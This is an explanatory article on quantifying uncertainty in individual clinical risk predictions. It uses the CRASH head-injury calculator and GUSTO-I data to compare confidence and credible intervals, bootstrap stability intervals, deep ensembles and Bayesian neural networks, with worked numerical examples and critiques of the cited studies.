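# Uncertainty in individual clinical risk predictions: bootstrapping, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes

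## What does an interval around a patient's risk mean?

A clinical risk model uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure or scan findings, to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will later have some medical event. Those facts are the model's *predictors*, and the probability is the person's *risk*. General practitioners in the UK use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years before they discuss lifestyle changes or statins. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, estimate that thousands of new models are produced each year. Most of them give the doctor one number per patient and no indication of how far off it might be.

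The CRASH calculator for head injuries is an exception. *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury* (MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators, 2008) reports its models, which are based on 10,008 adults in a trial of steroids after head injury. All had entered the trial within eight hours of the injury, with a score of 14 or less on the Glasgow coma scale (a measure of consciousness on which 15 is fully alert). The models predict death within 14 days and an "unfavourable outcome" at six months, meaning death, a vegetative state or severe disability. The basic version uses age, coma score, whether the pupils react to light, and whether the patient has a major injury outside the head. A second version adds five findings from a CT scan.

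Riley and colleagues show the calculator's output for a hypothetical 54-year-old. The risk of an unfavourable outcome is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693.

Both figures come from logistic regression. The model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of the outcome, ln(r/(1−r)), which a formula converts back into the risk r. The weights are estimates, and another 10,008 patients would have produced slightly different ones. Standard statistical theory estimates how much the weights would likely differ, and this gives a standard error for the patient's log-odds. The ends of the interval, 0.477 and 0.693, correspond to log-odds of −0.09 and 0.81. The midpoint of these log-odds is 0.36, which converts back to a risk of 0.59, and the half-width of 0.45 is 1.96 standard errors of about 0.23 each.

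### What the 0.59 refers to

A risk of 0.59 means the model estimates that, of 100 people with the same predictor values as this patient, 59 will have died or be severely disabled at six months. Sealed Envelope, which built the online calculator, warns that the predictions reflect average outcomes and can only support clinical judgment.

A patient belongs to indefinitely many groups, and a different set of predictors puts the patient in a different group and so changes the risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) call this the reference class problem in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. For example, a doctor who adds the CT findings to the CRASH calculator will usually get a new number for the same patient, but the old number was not a mistake. A patient's "true risk" here therefore means the actual frequency of the outcome among all patients who share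 that patient's values on the chosen predictors, and it always depends on which predictors are chosen.

Developers usually judge a model by two properties, which also describe groups of patients. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the C statistic, also called the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The CRASH models scored above 0.80 on the data used to develop them and 0.77 on 8,509 patients from 11 other studies.

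*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.2 should have the outcome. Calibration can fail when a model is applied to new patients. *Mortality and One-Year Functional Outcome in Elderly and Very Old Patients* applied the CRASH model to 97 Norwegians aged 65 or over with severe head injuries. Of these, 48 died within 14 days, and the odds of death that CRASH predicted were 2.65 times the observed odds.

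Neither calibration nor discrimination is enough to establish how far one patient's predicted risk can be trusted. In the CRASH trial, 37% of patients had an unfavourable outcome, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.37 would be perfectly calibrated in that population but useless for telling patients apart. A good C statistic rules out that model, but individual predictions can still be wrong. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.59 for a large group in which half the patients have a true risk of 0.40 and half have a true risk of 0.78. Calibration looks perfect because the group average is right, but the prediction is off by 0.19 for every patient.

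### Intervals for the risk and intervals for the outcome

An interval's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Its *width* is the distance between its ends. Widening an interval can improve its coverage but makes it less informative. An interval from 0 to 1, for example, always contains the true risk but is useless. Riley and colleagues give 0.081 to 0.891 as an example of an interval so wide that the model may not be precise enough to inform a decision.

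An *outcome interval* is meant to cover what will happen to the patient, while a *risk interval* is meant to cover the patient's risk. Outcome intervals make sense when the outcome is a quantity. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) predicted a score on a 0-to-100 scale in a study of burnout and depression among students. Each interval was the prediction plus or minus 17.7 points. This margin was set from the model's errors on a separate half of the data so that about 90% of new scores should fall inside. Among 89 further students, 84.3% of scores did, a shortfall that chance could explain. The main problem was the 35.4-point width, which left too wide a range of possible scores for any one student.

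With a yes/no outcome there is nothing in between to put bounds on. The possible outcome sets are "yes", "no" and "either" (an empty set is formally possible and always wrong). Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, write the two requirements side by side. Let X be the patient's predictors, Y the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and r(X) the true risk. For a 95% guarantee, an outcome set S and a risk interval C must satisfy

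$$P(Y \in S(X)) \geq 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(r(X) \in C(X)) \geq 0.95.$$

In their example, every patient's risk is exactly 0.5 and the developers know this for certain. The risk interval can then shrink to the single point 0.5, but the outcome set must still be "either" for at least 90% of patients. A single answer is wrong half the time, so a method that may err on 5% of patients can give single answers to at most 10% of them. Much the same is true of the CRASH patient. The answer "unfavourable" on its own would be wrong for 41 in 100 such people, so any cautious outcome set is "either", from which the doctor learns nothing new. For a yes/no outcome, the informative interval is the one around the risk. The outcome itself is 0 or 1, so it will never fall between 0.477 and 0.693, but this is not a defect in the interval.

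Risk intervals need stronger assumptions than outcome sets. Some methods guarantee the coverage of outcome sets while assuming little more than that new patients resemble the old ones. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that no comparable method can give precise intervals for the risk. When predictors such as age and blood pressure take continuous values, hardly any two patients match exactly, so the data usually contain only one outcome for each combination of values. The data then look the same whether every patient's risk is 0.5 or each patient's risk is either 0 or 1 in no discernible pattern. An interval that must be valid in both cases has to be wide. Every narrow risk interval therefore rests on an assumption about how risk varies between similar patients, and logistic regression makes a strong one. The coverage of a risk interval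 is also much harder to check, because nobody observes a patient's true risk, only the outcome.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two patients with identical predictors can leave hospital in very different states. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when we know the risk exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the risk itself, and Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts.

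*Estimation uncertainty* comes from the limited number of patients in the development sample. A second trial of the same size would have given different weights.

*Modelling-choice uncertainty* arises because reasonable developers can model the same data differently. The CRASH collaborators dropped predictors that missed a 5% significance level, and found that age made no difference to early deaths until about 40, after which the log-odds rose linearly with age. Another team might have kept the dropped predictors or fitted a smooth curve for age, and would have given our 54-year-old a somewhat different risk.

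*Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences in measurement and population between where a model was developed and where it is used, as with the elderly Norwegians. Machine learning researchers call such differences dataset shift.

The interval from 0.477 to 0.693 reflects only the first of these three. A classical confidence interval takes the choice of model, the measurements and the population as fixed, and Barreñada and colleagues found that the uncertainty it omits can be much larger than the uncertainty it includes. This is easy to miss because papers use the same term differently. Barreñada and colleagues use "model uncertainty" for the effect of modelling choices, while papers on neural networks often use it for epistemic uncertainty as a whole. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) points out that many of those papers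 nevertheless count only the uncertainty in the weights.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence of the distinction in which what can be removed depends on what one allows to change: more patients, more predictors or a more flexible model. In CRASH, for example, whether a patient's brain has shifted to one side is part of the aleatoric uncertainty for the basic model but a predictor in the CT version. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the textbook definition with a constructed case in which no amount of data from the usual source reveals a certain fact, but a single observation from elsewhere does. Something similar holds for applicability uncertainty. The CRASH collaborators found that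 a low coma score predicted early death more strongly in low and middle income countries than in rich ones, which more patients from rich countries would never have revealed.

### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

The CRASH interval is a *confidence interval*, so its 95% describes the procedure used to compute it. Suppose the collaborators ran the trial a thousand times with fresh patients, refitted the model each time and recomputed the interval for the same 54-year-old. If the model has the right form, about 950 of those intervals would contain the patient's true risk. The theory gives no probability that the particular interval on the screen contains the true risk, because both are fixed and the interval either contains it or does not.

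A *credible interval* is a range that contains the patient's risk with a stated probability, which is how most people want to read an interval. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where the developer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses which values of the model's weights are plausible before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, the *posterior*. Each set of weights implies a risk for the patient, so the posterior over weights also gives a posterior over that risk. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior over the risk, so the risk has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior, the model and the data. If the prior is poor, the interval may seldom contain the true risk.

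Bootstrapping gives confidence intervals, while Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes give credible intervals. The two are nearly the same with thousands of patients, a few predictors and a vague prior, but they can diverge in small samples and in models with very many weights.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A posterior over the risk is one kind of *risk distribution*, the full spread of risks that a method assigns to one patient. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) places risk distributions at the top of a scale of model outputs. A "yes" or "no" is at the bottom. A probability is above that and can represent aleatoric uncertainty, but only a distribution over probabilities can also represent epistemic uncertainty.

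Once there is such a distribution, simple algebra separates the two. If the risk were known to be r, the variance of a yes/no outcome would be r(1−r), which is largest at r = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. When r is itself uncertain, the law of total variance adds a second term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[r(1-r)] + \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) treats the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. Suppose doctors know that patient A's risk is 0.30. Patient B has a rare combination of predictors, and B's risk is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55.

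| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.30 | (0.05 + 0.55)/2 = 0.30 |
| Aleatoric, E[r(1−r)] | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 | (0.0475 + 0.2475)/2 = 0.1475 |
| Epistemic, Var(r) | 0 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Total, Var(Y) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The totals are equal because the total is always m(1−m), where m is the mean risk, so it carries no information beyond the mean. A calculator that averages over the risk distribution and prints 0.30 for both patients discards the only difference between them. Sale and colleagues interpret the epistemic term as the expected drop in squared prediction error from learning the true risk. For B, the prediction 0.30 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and learning which of the two risks applies would reduce it to 0.1475 on average. A's risk is already known, so A's epistemic term is zero.

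Patients like B exist in practice. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained many copies of one neural network on intensive-care records, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights. A set of models trained for the same task is called an *ensemble*. The copies performed almost identically on the patients as a whole but gave widely different probabilities of death for some individuals.

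Variance is convenient, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) object in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it is not highest where ignorance seems greatest. A risk equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 has a variance of 0.083, while a risk known to be either 0 or 1, with even odds, has a variance of 0.25. Many neural-network papers instead use entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. Entropy can be split the same way. A and B both have a total of 0.88 bits, of which 0.24 are epistemic for B and none for A.

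The same calculation works for the 54-year-old if the CRASH confidence interval is treated as a probability distribution for the risk, which is not strictly correct but is a reasonable approximation at this sample size. The risk then has a standard deviation of about 0.056 and a variance of about 0.003. The total variance of the outcome is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242, so estimation uncertainty makes up little more than 1% of the uncertainty about what will happen to this patient. A trial twice the size would roughly halve the 0.003 and leave the other 0.239 unchanged.

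## How does bootstrapping give an interval for one patient?

A confidence interval describes what would happen if researchers repeated their study many times with new patients. They can rarely repeat it even once, and many kinds of model have no formula for how the results would vary. Bootstrapping, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, imitates the repeated studies using the patients the researchers already have. Following the *plug-in principle*, they use their sample in place of the population and draw new samples from it.

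### Resample, refit, predict

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out the procedure for a risk model developed on N patients:

1. Develop the model on all N patients and use it to predict the risk of the patient in question.
2. Draw N patients at random from the development data, with replacement, so that one patient may appear three times and another not at all.
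3. Develop a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every step that produced the original.
4. Use the new model to predict the same patient's risk.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B models and therefore B predictions. Riley and Collins suggest a B of at least 200.
6. Sort the predictions. The points that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

Patients are drawn with replacement because drawing N patients without it would reproduce the original dataset. A given patient has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37, of never being drawn, so each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients. The samples must have size N because predictions vary more between small studies than between large ones.

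Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.20, and 40 bootstrap models give these invented predictions for the same patient, sorted from lowest to highest:

| Rank | Predicted risks |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | **0.07**, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.15 |
| 11–20 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.17, 0.17, 0.18, 0.18, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.20 |
| 21–30 | 0.20, 0.21, 0.21, 0.22, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 |
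| 31–40 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.35, 0.38, **0.46** |

For a 95% interval, we drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the 40 predictions, which is one at each end. The other 38 run from 0.09 to 0.38, which is the patient's interval. (Statistical software interpolates between neighbouring values, which changes the ends slightly.) With 40 models, each end depends on a single prediction, so real analyses use more. With 200 models there are five predictions beyond each end, and with 10,000 there are 250. Extra models make the ends more exact, but only more patients or a different way of modelling can narrow the interval.

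Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If the developers kept only the predictors that passed a significance test, they must repeat the test in every bootstrap sample and use whichever predictors pass. They must also repeat any *tuning*, which means choosing the settings that control how closely a model follows its data. Otherwise the intervals leave out part of the estimation uncertainty. In 1989 the statisticians Altman and Andersen bootstrapped a survival model that selected its own predictors, and Riley and Collins report that the resulting intervals were markedly wider than those computed from the final model alone. A developer who decided from a graph that age matters only after 40 can't inspect a new graph for each of 10,000 bootstrap samples, and has to replace that judgement with an automatic rule or leave it out.

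### The shortcut for ordinary logistic regression

The CRASH interval needed no resampling. When developers fit a logistic regression with a fixed list of predictors and no penalty on the weights, the software also estimates a *variance-covariance matrix*, V. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries show how the errors in two weights move together. Let x be a list made up of the number 1 (for the intercept) and the patient's predictor values, and let β̂ be the estimated weights. The patient's log-odds and its standard error are

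$$\hat\eta = x^{\top}\hat\beta, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{x^{\top} V x}.$$

The interval for the log-odds is η̂ ± 1.96 × SE, and converting both ends back to risks gives

$$\left[\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\eta-1.96\,\mathrm{SE})}},\ \ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\eta+1.96\,\mathrm{SE})}}\ \right].$$

An invented model has one predictor, the patient's age in decades above 60. The intercept is −2 with variance 0.02, the weight is 0.5 with variance 0.01, and for simplicity their errors are uncorrelated. A 60-year-old has log-odds of −2 with a standard error of √0.02 = 0.14, so the risk is 0.12 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.15. A 90-year-old has log-odds of −2 + 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 with a standard error of √(0.02 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.33, so the risk is 0.38 with an interval from 0.24 to 0.54. The 90-year-old's interval is wider because any error in the weight is multiplied by 3 in that patient's log-odds and by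 0 in the 60-year-old's.

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, convert this variance into the number of people with exactly this patient's predictor values whose outcomes, if counted, would give an equally precise estimate. For the 54-year-old in the CRASH example, that number is just under 80, although the collaborators fitted the model to 10,008 patients.

The shortcut treats the final list of predictors as fixed, so the CRASH interval leaves out the uncertainty from selecting them. The formula also doesn't apply to penalised models, random forests or neural networks. Bootstrapping works with all of them, but requires developing the model B more times.

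### The same model on 40,830 patients and on 500

Riley and colleagues used bootstrapping to show how much the size of the development sample matters. Their data came from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. It recorded 2,851 deaths within 30 days among 40,830 patients. They predicted these deaths from eight predictors using a *lasso* logistic regression. The lasso chooses the weights β that minimise

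$$-\log L(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data. The second term penalises large weights, which pulls them all towards zero and sets some to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects predictors. A larger λ means a stronger pull. Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest.

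Riley and colleagues fitted this model to all 40,830 patients and again to a random 500, of whom 35 had died. They then made 10,000 bootstrap models from each dataset and compared the predictions for the same five people. The model fitted to 500 patients gave one of them a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor might reassure a patient with a risk of 0.08 but would be alarmed by a risk of 0.58. The intervals from the full dataset were far narrower.

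The number of deaths explains much of this. A bootstrap sample from the 500 patients contains 35 deaths on average, but the count varies by chance from roughly 24 to 46, and all eight weights depend on those few deaths. The interval is also lopsided, extending 0.16 below the estimate and 0.34 above it. It is nearly symmetrical on the log-odds scale (1.3 below and 1.5 above), but converting back to risks stretches the upper half.

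### Four levels of stability

A bootstrap interval can only be compared with the truth in an artificial population. Riley and Collins built one in which half the people have the outcome. One predictor, X, carries all the information about risk, and the other ten are noise. They drew a sample, fitted a lasso logistic regression to all eleven predictors, applied it to 100,000 other people, and repeated this with 1,000 fresh samples. Each sample came from the population itself, a process that bootstrapping only imitates. They judged the models' agreement at four levels, from the whole population to one person.

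| Level | What they compared between models | Result with 100 patients per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean | Average predicted risk (the true value is 0.50) | 95% of models between 0.42 and 0.58 |
| 2. Distribution | The whole spread of predicted risks, and so calibration | Calibration curves varied substantially |
| 3. Subgroups | Average predicted risk of people with X below −1 | Mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 |
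| 4. Individuals | Predicted risk of one person whose true risk is about 0.5 | From 0.14 to 0.85 |

A sample large enough to estimate the overall risk can be far too small for predicting an individual's risk. A common rule is to include enough patients to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. In this population that means 1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.05, which gives 385 patients. At that size the calibration curves were fairly stable, but predictions for individuals still varied a great deal. Even with 5,000 patients, predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6.

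Riley and Collins then used real data, bootstrapping models of the GUSTO-I deaths. They summarised the results by the average absolute difference between a patient's original prediction and the bootstrap predictions. For an ordinary logistic regression with seven predictors, this difference was 0.0027 when the model was fitted to all 40,830 patients and 0.03 when it was fitted to 300. In the smaller sample, a patient with an original prediction of 0.5 had bootstrap predictions from 0.1 to 0.8.

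The results also depended on the algorithm. With 752 patients and 20 noise variables added to the seven predictors, the average difference was 0.029 for the lasso and 0.038 for a model that kept all 27. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.3, however, the lasso's bootstrap predictions still ran from about 0.1 to 0.6. On the original seven predictors, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average difference of 0.047 with the software's default settings, and patients with a predicted risk of 0.1 had bootstrap predictions anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Limiting each tree to a depth of three cut the average difference to 0.019, the same as for a lasso on those data. When 300 of the 752 patients were set aside to recalibrate the forest, the average difference rose again to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

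Riley and Collins call the range of bootstrap predictions a *stability interval* and object to the term "confidence interval". A confidence interval implies that a true value probably lies inside it, whereas in their view no fitted model is true and an individual's true risk is hard to define. The objection is partly about terminology, since a patient's true risk can be defined once the predictors are fixed. But it also matters in practice, because resampling shows how much a modelling procedure's predictions vary between samples, and this variation equals the likely distance from the true risk only if the procedure is right on average.

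### When the interval misleads

Bootstrapping treats the development patients as independent draws from the population in which doctors will use the model. If patients in the same hospital resemble each other, drawing them one at a time overstates the information in the data and makes the interval too narrow. Developers can draw whole hospitals instead. Resampling cannot represent patients who were never in the data, such as the elderly Norwegians in the CRASH example, so the interval leaves out applicability uncertainty. It also leaves out most modelling-choice uncertainty, because every bootstrap model uses the same modelling procedure.

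The sample must also be large enough to represent the population. Suppose three of 500 patients have a rare complication. About one bootstrap sample in 20 will contain none of them, and a model fitted to such a sample can't estimate the complication's effect. If all three patients survived, no bootstrap sample will contain a death among patients with the complication, so their predicted risks may be close together but far too low. A bootstrap sample may also include the same outlier several times, which can distort the whole model when the dataset is small.

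Penalised models raise a harder problem, because penalties introduce bias on purpose. Suppose a predictor's true weight is 1.0 and the lasso shrinks the estimate to 0.8. The same penalty applies to every bootstrap model, so their weights scatter around 0.8 or lower, say from 0.4 to 0.9. That range captures the variation among penalised models but not the bias they share. *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013) found in simulations that this bias was large enough to make percentile intervals, which are read directly off the sorted values, fail. Basic intervals did much better. They reflect the bootstrap values around the original estimate, which turns 0.4 to 0.9 into 0.7 to 1.2.

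Bootstrap intervals for a penalised model's weights can have too little coverage even on average, where weights with too much coverage can offset those with too little. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, simulated datasets of 200 observations with 20, 100 or 200 predictors and fitted ridge regression, which shrinks weights but never to exactly zero. Bayesian credible intervals reached the intended coverage when averaged over all the weights. Bootstrap intervals fell short, and by more as the number of predictors grew, because refitting a penalised model to resampled data added further bias. The shortfall was larger still with the lasso.

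The lasso has a second difficulty. Chatterjee and Lahiri found in 2010 that, for linear regression, the ordinary bootstrap is *inconsistent* for the lasso, meaning that the bootstrap distribution does not settle on the right one even as the number of patients grows. Choudhury and Das (2024), in *Bootstrapping Lasso in Generalized Linear Models*, showed that the problem extends to a family of models that includes logistic regression. It arises when some predictors have no effect. The lasso may give such a predictor a tiny positive or negative weight by chance, and the bootstrap then resamples as if that sign were real. Choudhury and Das set very small estimates to exactly zero before resampling, and proved that this corrected bootstrap approximates the right distribution.

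In small samples, even corrected methods can give intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap* (2025) tested one-sided 90% intervals in simulations with 25 weights. For a weight of 1.0, 75% of the intervals contained the true value with 30 observations and 88% with 100. For survival models, *Model-based bootstrap inference for Cox models after Lasso selection* (2026) found that in many settings bootstrapping improved on intervals that ignore the selection of predictors, though the size of the improvement depended on the sample size and the weight.

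These results concern individual weights, but a doctor needs the patient's risk, where errors in the weights can partly cancel out. If two predictors are closely correlated, one bootstrap model may keep the first and another the second, yet both may give the patient nearly the same risk. The lasso results therefore don't show that the interval from 0.08 to 0.58 is wrong, but they do mean that theory doesn't guarantee it 95% coverage. Riley and colleagues also require the model to be well calibrated, whatever method is used to quantify uncertainty, because otherwise the interval describes the variation of predictions that are wrong on average.

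### Deep ensembles: changing only the seed

Neural networks add another source of variation. A network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a few patients at a time in random order, so it usually ends at one of many possible sets of weights. This is why the intensive-care networks that Dusenberry and colleagues trained disagreed about individual patients. Networks trained on different bootstrap samples differ in their data as well as in their starting weights and patient order.

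*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training every network in a *deep ensemble* on the full dataset and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Each network gets the full dataset because networks usually perform better with more data, and a bootstrap sample leaves out over a third of the patients. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and their disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

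That disagreement does not reflect how the prediction would change with a different sample of patients. For example, if the ensemble consisted of logistic regressions fitted to the same data by a standard, non-random algorithm, every member would be identical and the interval would have zero width, even with only 50 patients.

How much this omission matters for neural networks depends on the task. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) splits the bootstrap's epistemic uncertainty, measured with entropy, into a part due to resampling and a part due to the seed. Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 bootstrap versions of each dataset (10 on each of 10 for the largest). They gave each example a random weight instead of drawing examples with replacement, so that no example was left out entirely. Deep ensembles recovered 84% to 98% of the seed part. The resampling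 part was smaller than the seed part in all four tasks, at 0.11 times its size for a set of 50,000 everyday images, 0.30 and 0.37 for two larger datasets, and 0.66 for 900 images of skin lesions.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, but their one medical task gives the weakest support for this. Many clinical datasets are also tables with only a few hundred patients and a handful of predictors. Miller and Blume (2026) simulated such a dataset with 500 patients in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. Changing only the seed, as a deep ensemble does, gave ranges of 0.107 and 0.137 for two networks, compared with 0.389 and 0.491 when the data changed, so a deep ensemble would have missed most of the uncertainty in that simulation.

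With a neural network, however, developers can't tell whether training found the best solution for each bootstrap sample, so some of the interval's width may reflect poor training. Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, avoid this with a simplified image network whose training problem has a single best solution. They proved that bootstrapping correctly estimates how this network's predictions vary between samples. To prove that the predictions also centre on the right values, they had to assume that the inputs could separate the classes perfectly. In a clinical setting, this would mean that every patient's risk is 0 or 1, so the second proof doesn't apply to the intermediate risks that clinical models estimate.

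### Building the bootstrap into training

Bootstrapping normally measures instability after the developers have finished the model. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, use it to train a more stable one. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train a final network on the original data to minimise

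$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\log f_m(x_i) - \log f_\theta(x_i)\right|.$$

L(θ) is the usual measure of misfit to the data. The second term is the average distance, for each patient i, between the final network's log-risk and the log-risks from M bootstrap networks, and λ sets the weight of that distance. Each training step used 100 of the 200 bootstrap networks. The final network gives each patient a single risk, so any interval still has to come from the 200 bootstrap networks.

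Matijevic and Yau compared this "stable" network with a standard one on simulated data and three clinical datasets: GUSTO-I, the Framingham study of coronary heart disease (4,434 people) and SUPPORT (9,103 seriously ill hospital patients). They measured how far each prediction was from the median of the bootstrap predictions. They also counted "deviating" predictions, which were further from the median than 95% of the bootstrap predictions.

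| Dataset | Mean distance, standard | Mean distance, stable | Deviating, standard | Deviating, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.048 | 0.034 | 6% | 4% |
| GUSTO-I | 0.059 | 0.019 | 87% | 14% |
| Framingham | 0.088 | 0.057 | 55% | 21% |
| SUPPORT | 0.092 | 0.071 | 58% | 40% |

The AUROC hardly changed in any of the datasets. An average of all 200 bootstrap networks was more stable still, but Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because it is easier to explain. In the Framingham data, blood pressure was among the most important predictors in some of the 200 networks and among the least important in others. They measured importance with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the predictors. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the Shapley values of an averaged prediction are the average of the individual networks' values.

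The gains in the table also need careful interpretation. The sum of absolute distances to a set of numbers is smallest at their median, so the penalty pulls each prediction towards the same bootstrap median that Matijevic and Yau then use to score it. The 87% figure is also odd. If the standard network were another draw from the bootstrap distribution, about 5% of its predictions should deviate, as 6% did in the simulation. A network's errors for different patients are related, so a single network could deviate for many patients by chance. But the standard network may also have differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, in which case the comparison exaggerates how unstable ordinary training is.

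Above all, closeness to the bootstrap median is not closeness to the patient's true risk. The expected squared error of a predicted risk r̂ for a patient with true risk r has two parts:

$$E[(\hat r - r)^2] = (E[\hat r] - r)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat r).$$

Stability reduces only the second part, the variance. Suppose the true risk is 0.40. A method whose predictions centre on 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08 has an expected squared error of 0.0064. A more stable method whose predictions centre on 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected squared error of 0.0229, more than three times as large. Its intervals would be narrow and would nearly always miss the true risk. Miller and Blume make the same point about simple models such as logistic regression, which are more stable than neural networks but may be more biased when the true relationship is not a straight line on the log-odds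 scale.

The unchanged AUROC can't rule this out, since halving every predicted risk would leave it the same. A calibration check would catch that error, but Matijevic and Yau measured stability, ranking and the importance of predictors, and did not compare predicted risks with observed frequencies.

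## How does a Bayesian neural network give a distribution of risks?

Developers train a Bayesian neural network on a single dataset, then draw as many sets of weights as they like from its posterior. Each set defines a model that predicts a risk for the patient, and these risks form the patient's risk distribution. Bootstrapping instead fits each model to a different resampled dataset.

### Five sets of weights for one patient

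A neural network is a logistic regression with extra steps between the predictors and the log-odds. With one layer of extra steps, the risk r of a patient with predictors x₁, x₂ and so on is

$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ a_j + \sum_k u_{jk}x_k\Big), \qquad \ln\frac{r}{1-r} = b + \sum_j v_j h_j.$$

Each *hidden unit* h_j is a weighted sum of the predictors, with negative sums replaced by zero. The last step is a logistic regression on the hidden units. Larger networks stack many layers of hidden units. Let w be all the weights, including the constants a and b.

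Ordinary training searches for one w that fits the data well. The Bayesian version starts with a prior p(w), which is usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, with a mean of 0 and the same variance for all. The data D enter through the likelihood. If patient i has outcome yᵢ (1 or 0) and the network with weights w gives that patient risk rᵢ(w), then

$$p(D\mid w) = \prod_i r_i(w)^{y_i}\,(1-r_i(w))^{1-y_i}, \qquad p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

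To predict for a new patient, developers average the risk over the whole posterior p(w | D). In practice they draw S sets of weights and average the S risks:

$$P(Y=1\mid x, D) = \int r(x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \ \approx\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} r(x,w_s).$$

Take an invented network with one predictor, age in decades above 60, and one hidden unit. These are five draws from its posterior, applied to an 80-year-old (x = 2):

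| Draw | u | a | v | b | Hidden unit h | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −2.4 | 1.2 | −1.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.45 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 2.0 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.8 | 0.6 | −0.90 | 0.29 |

The mean risk is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.11. The epistemic part of the variance is therefore 0.011 and the aleatoric part 0.205. With several hundred draws, the developers would sort the risks and read off a 95% credible interval, as they would with bootstrap predictions.

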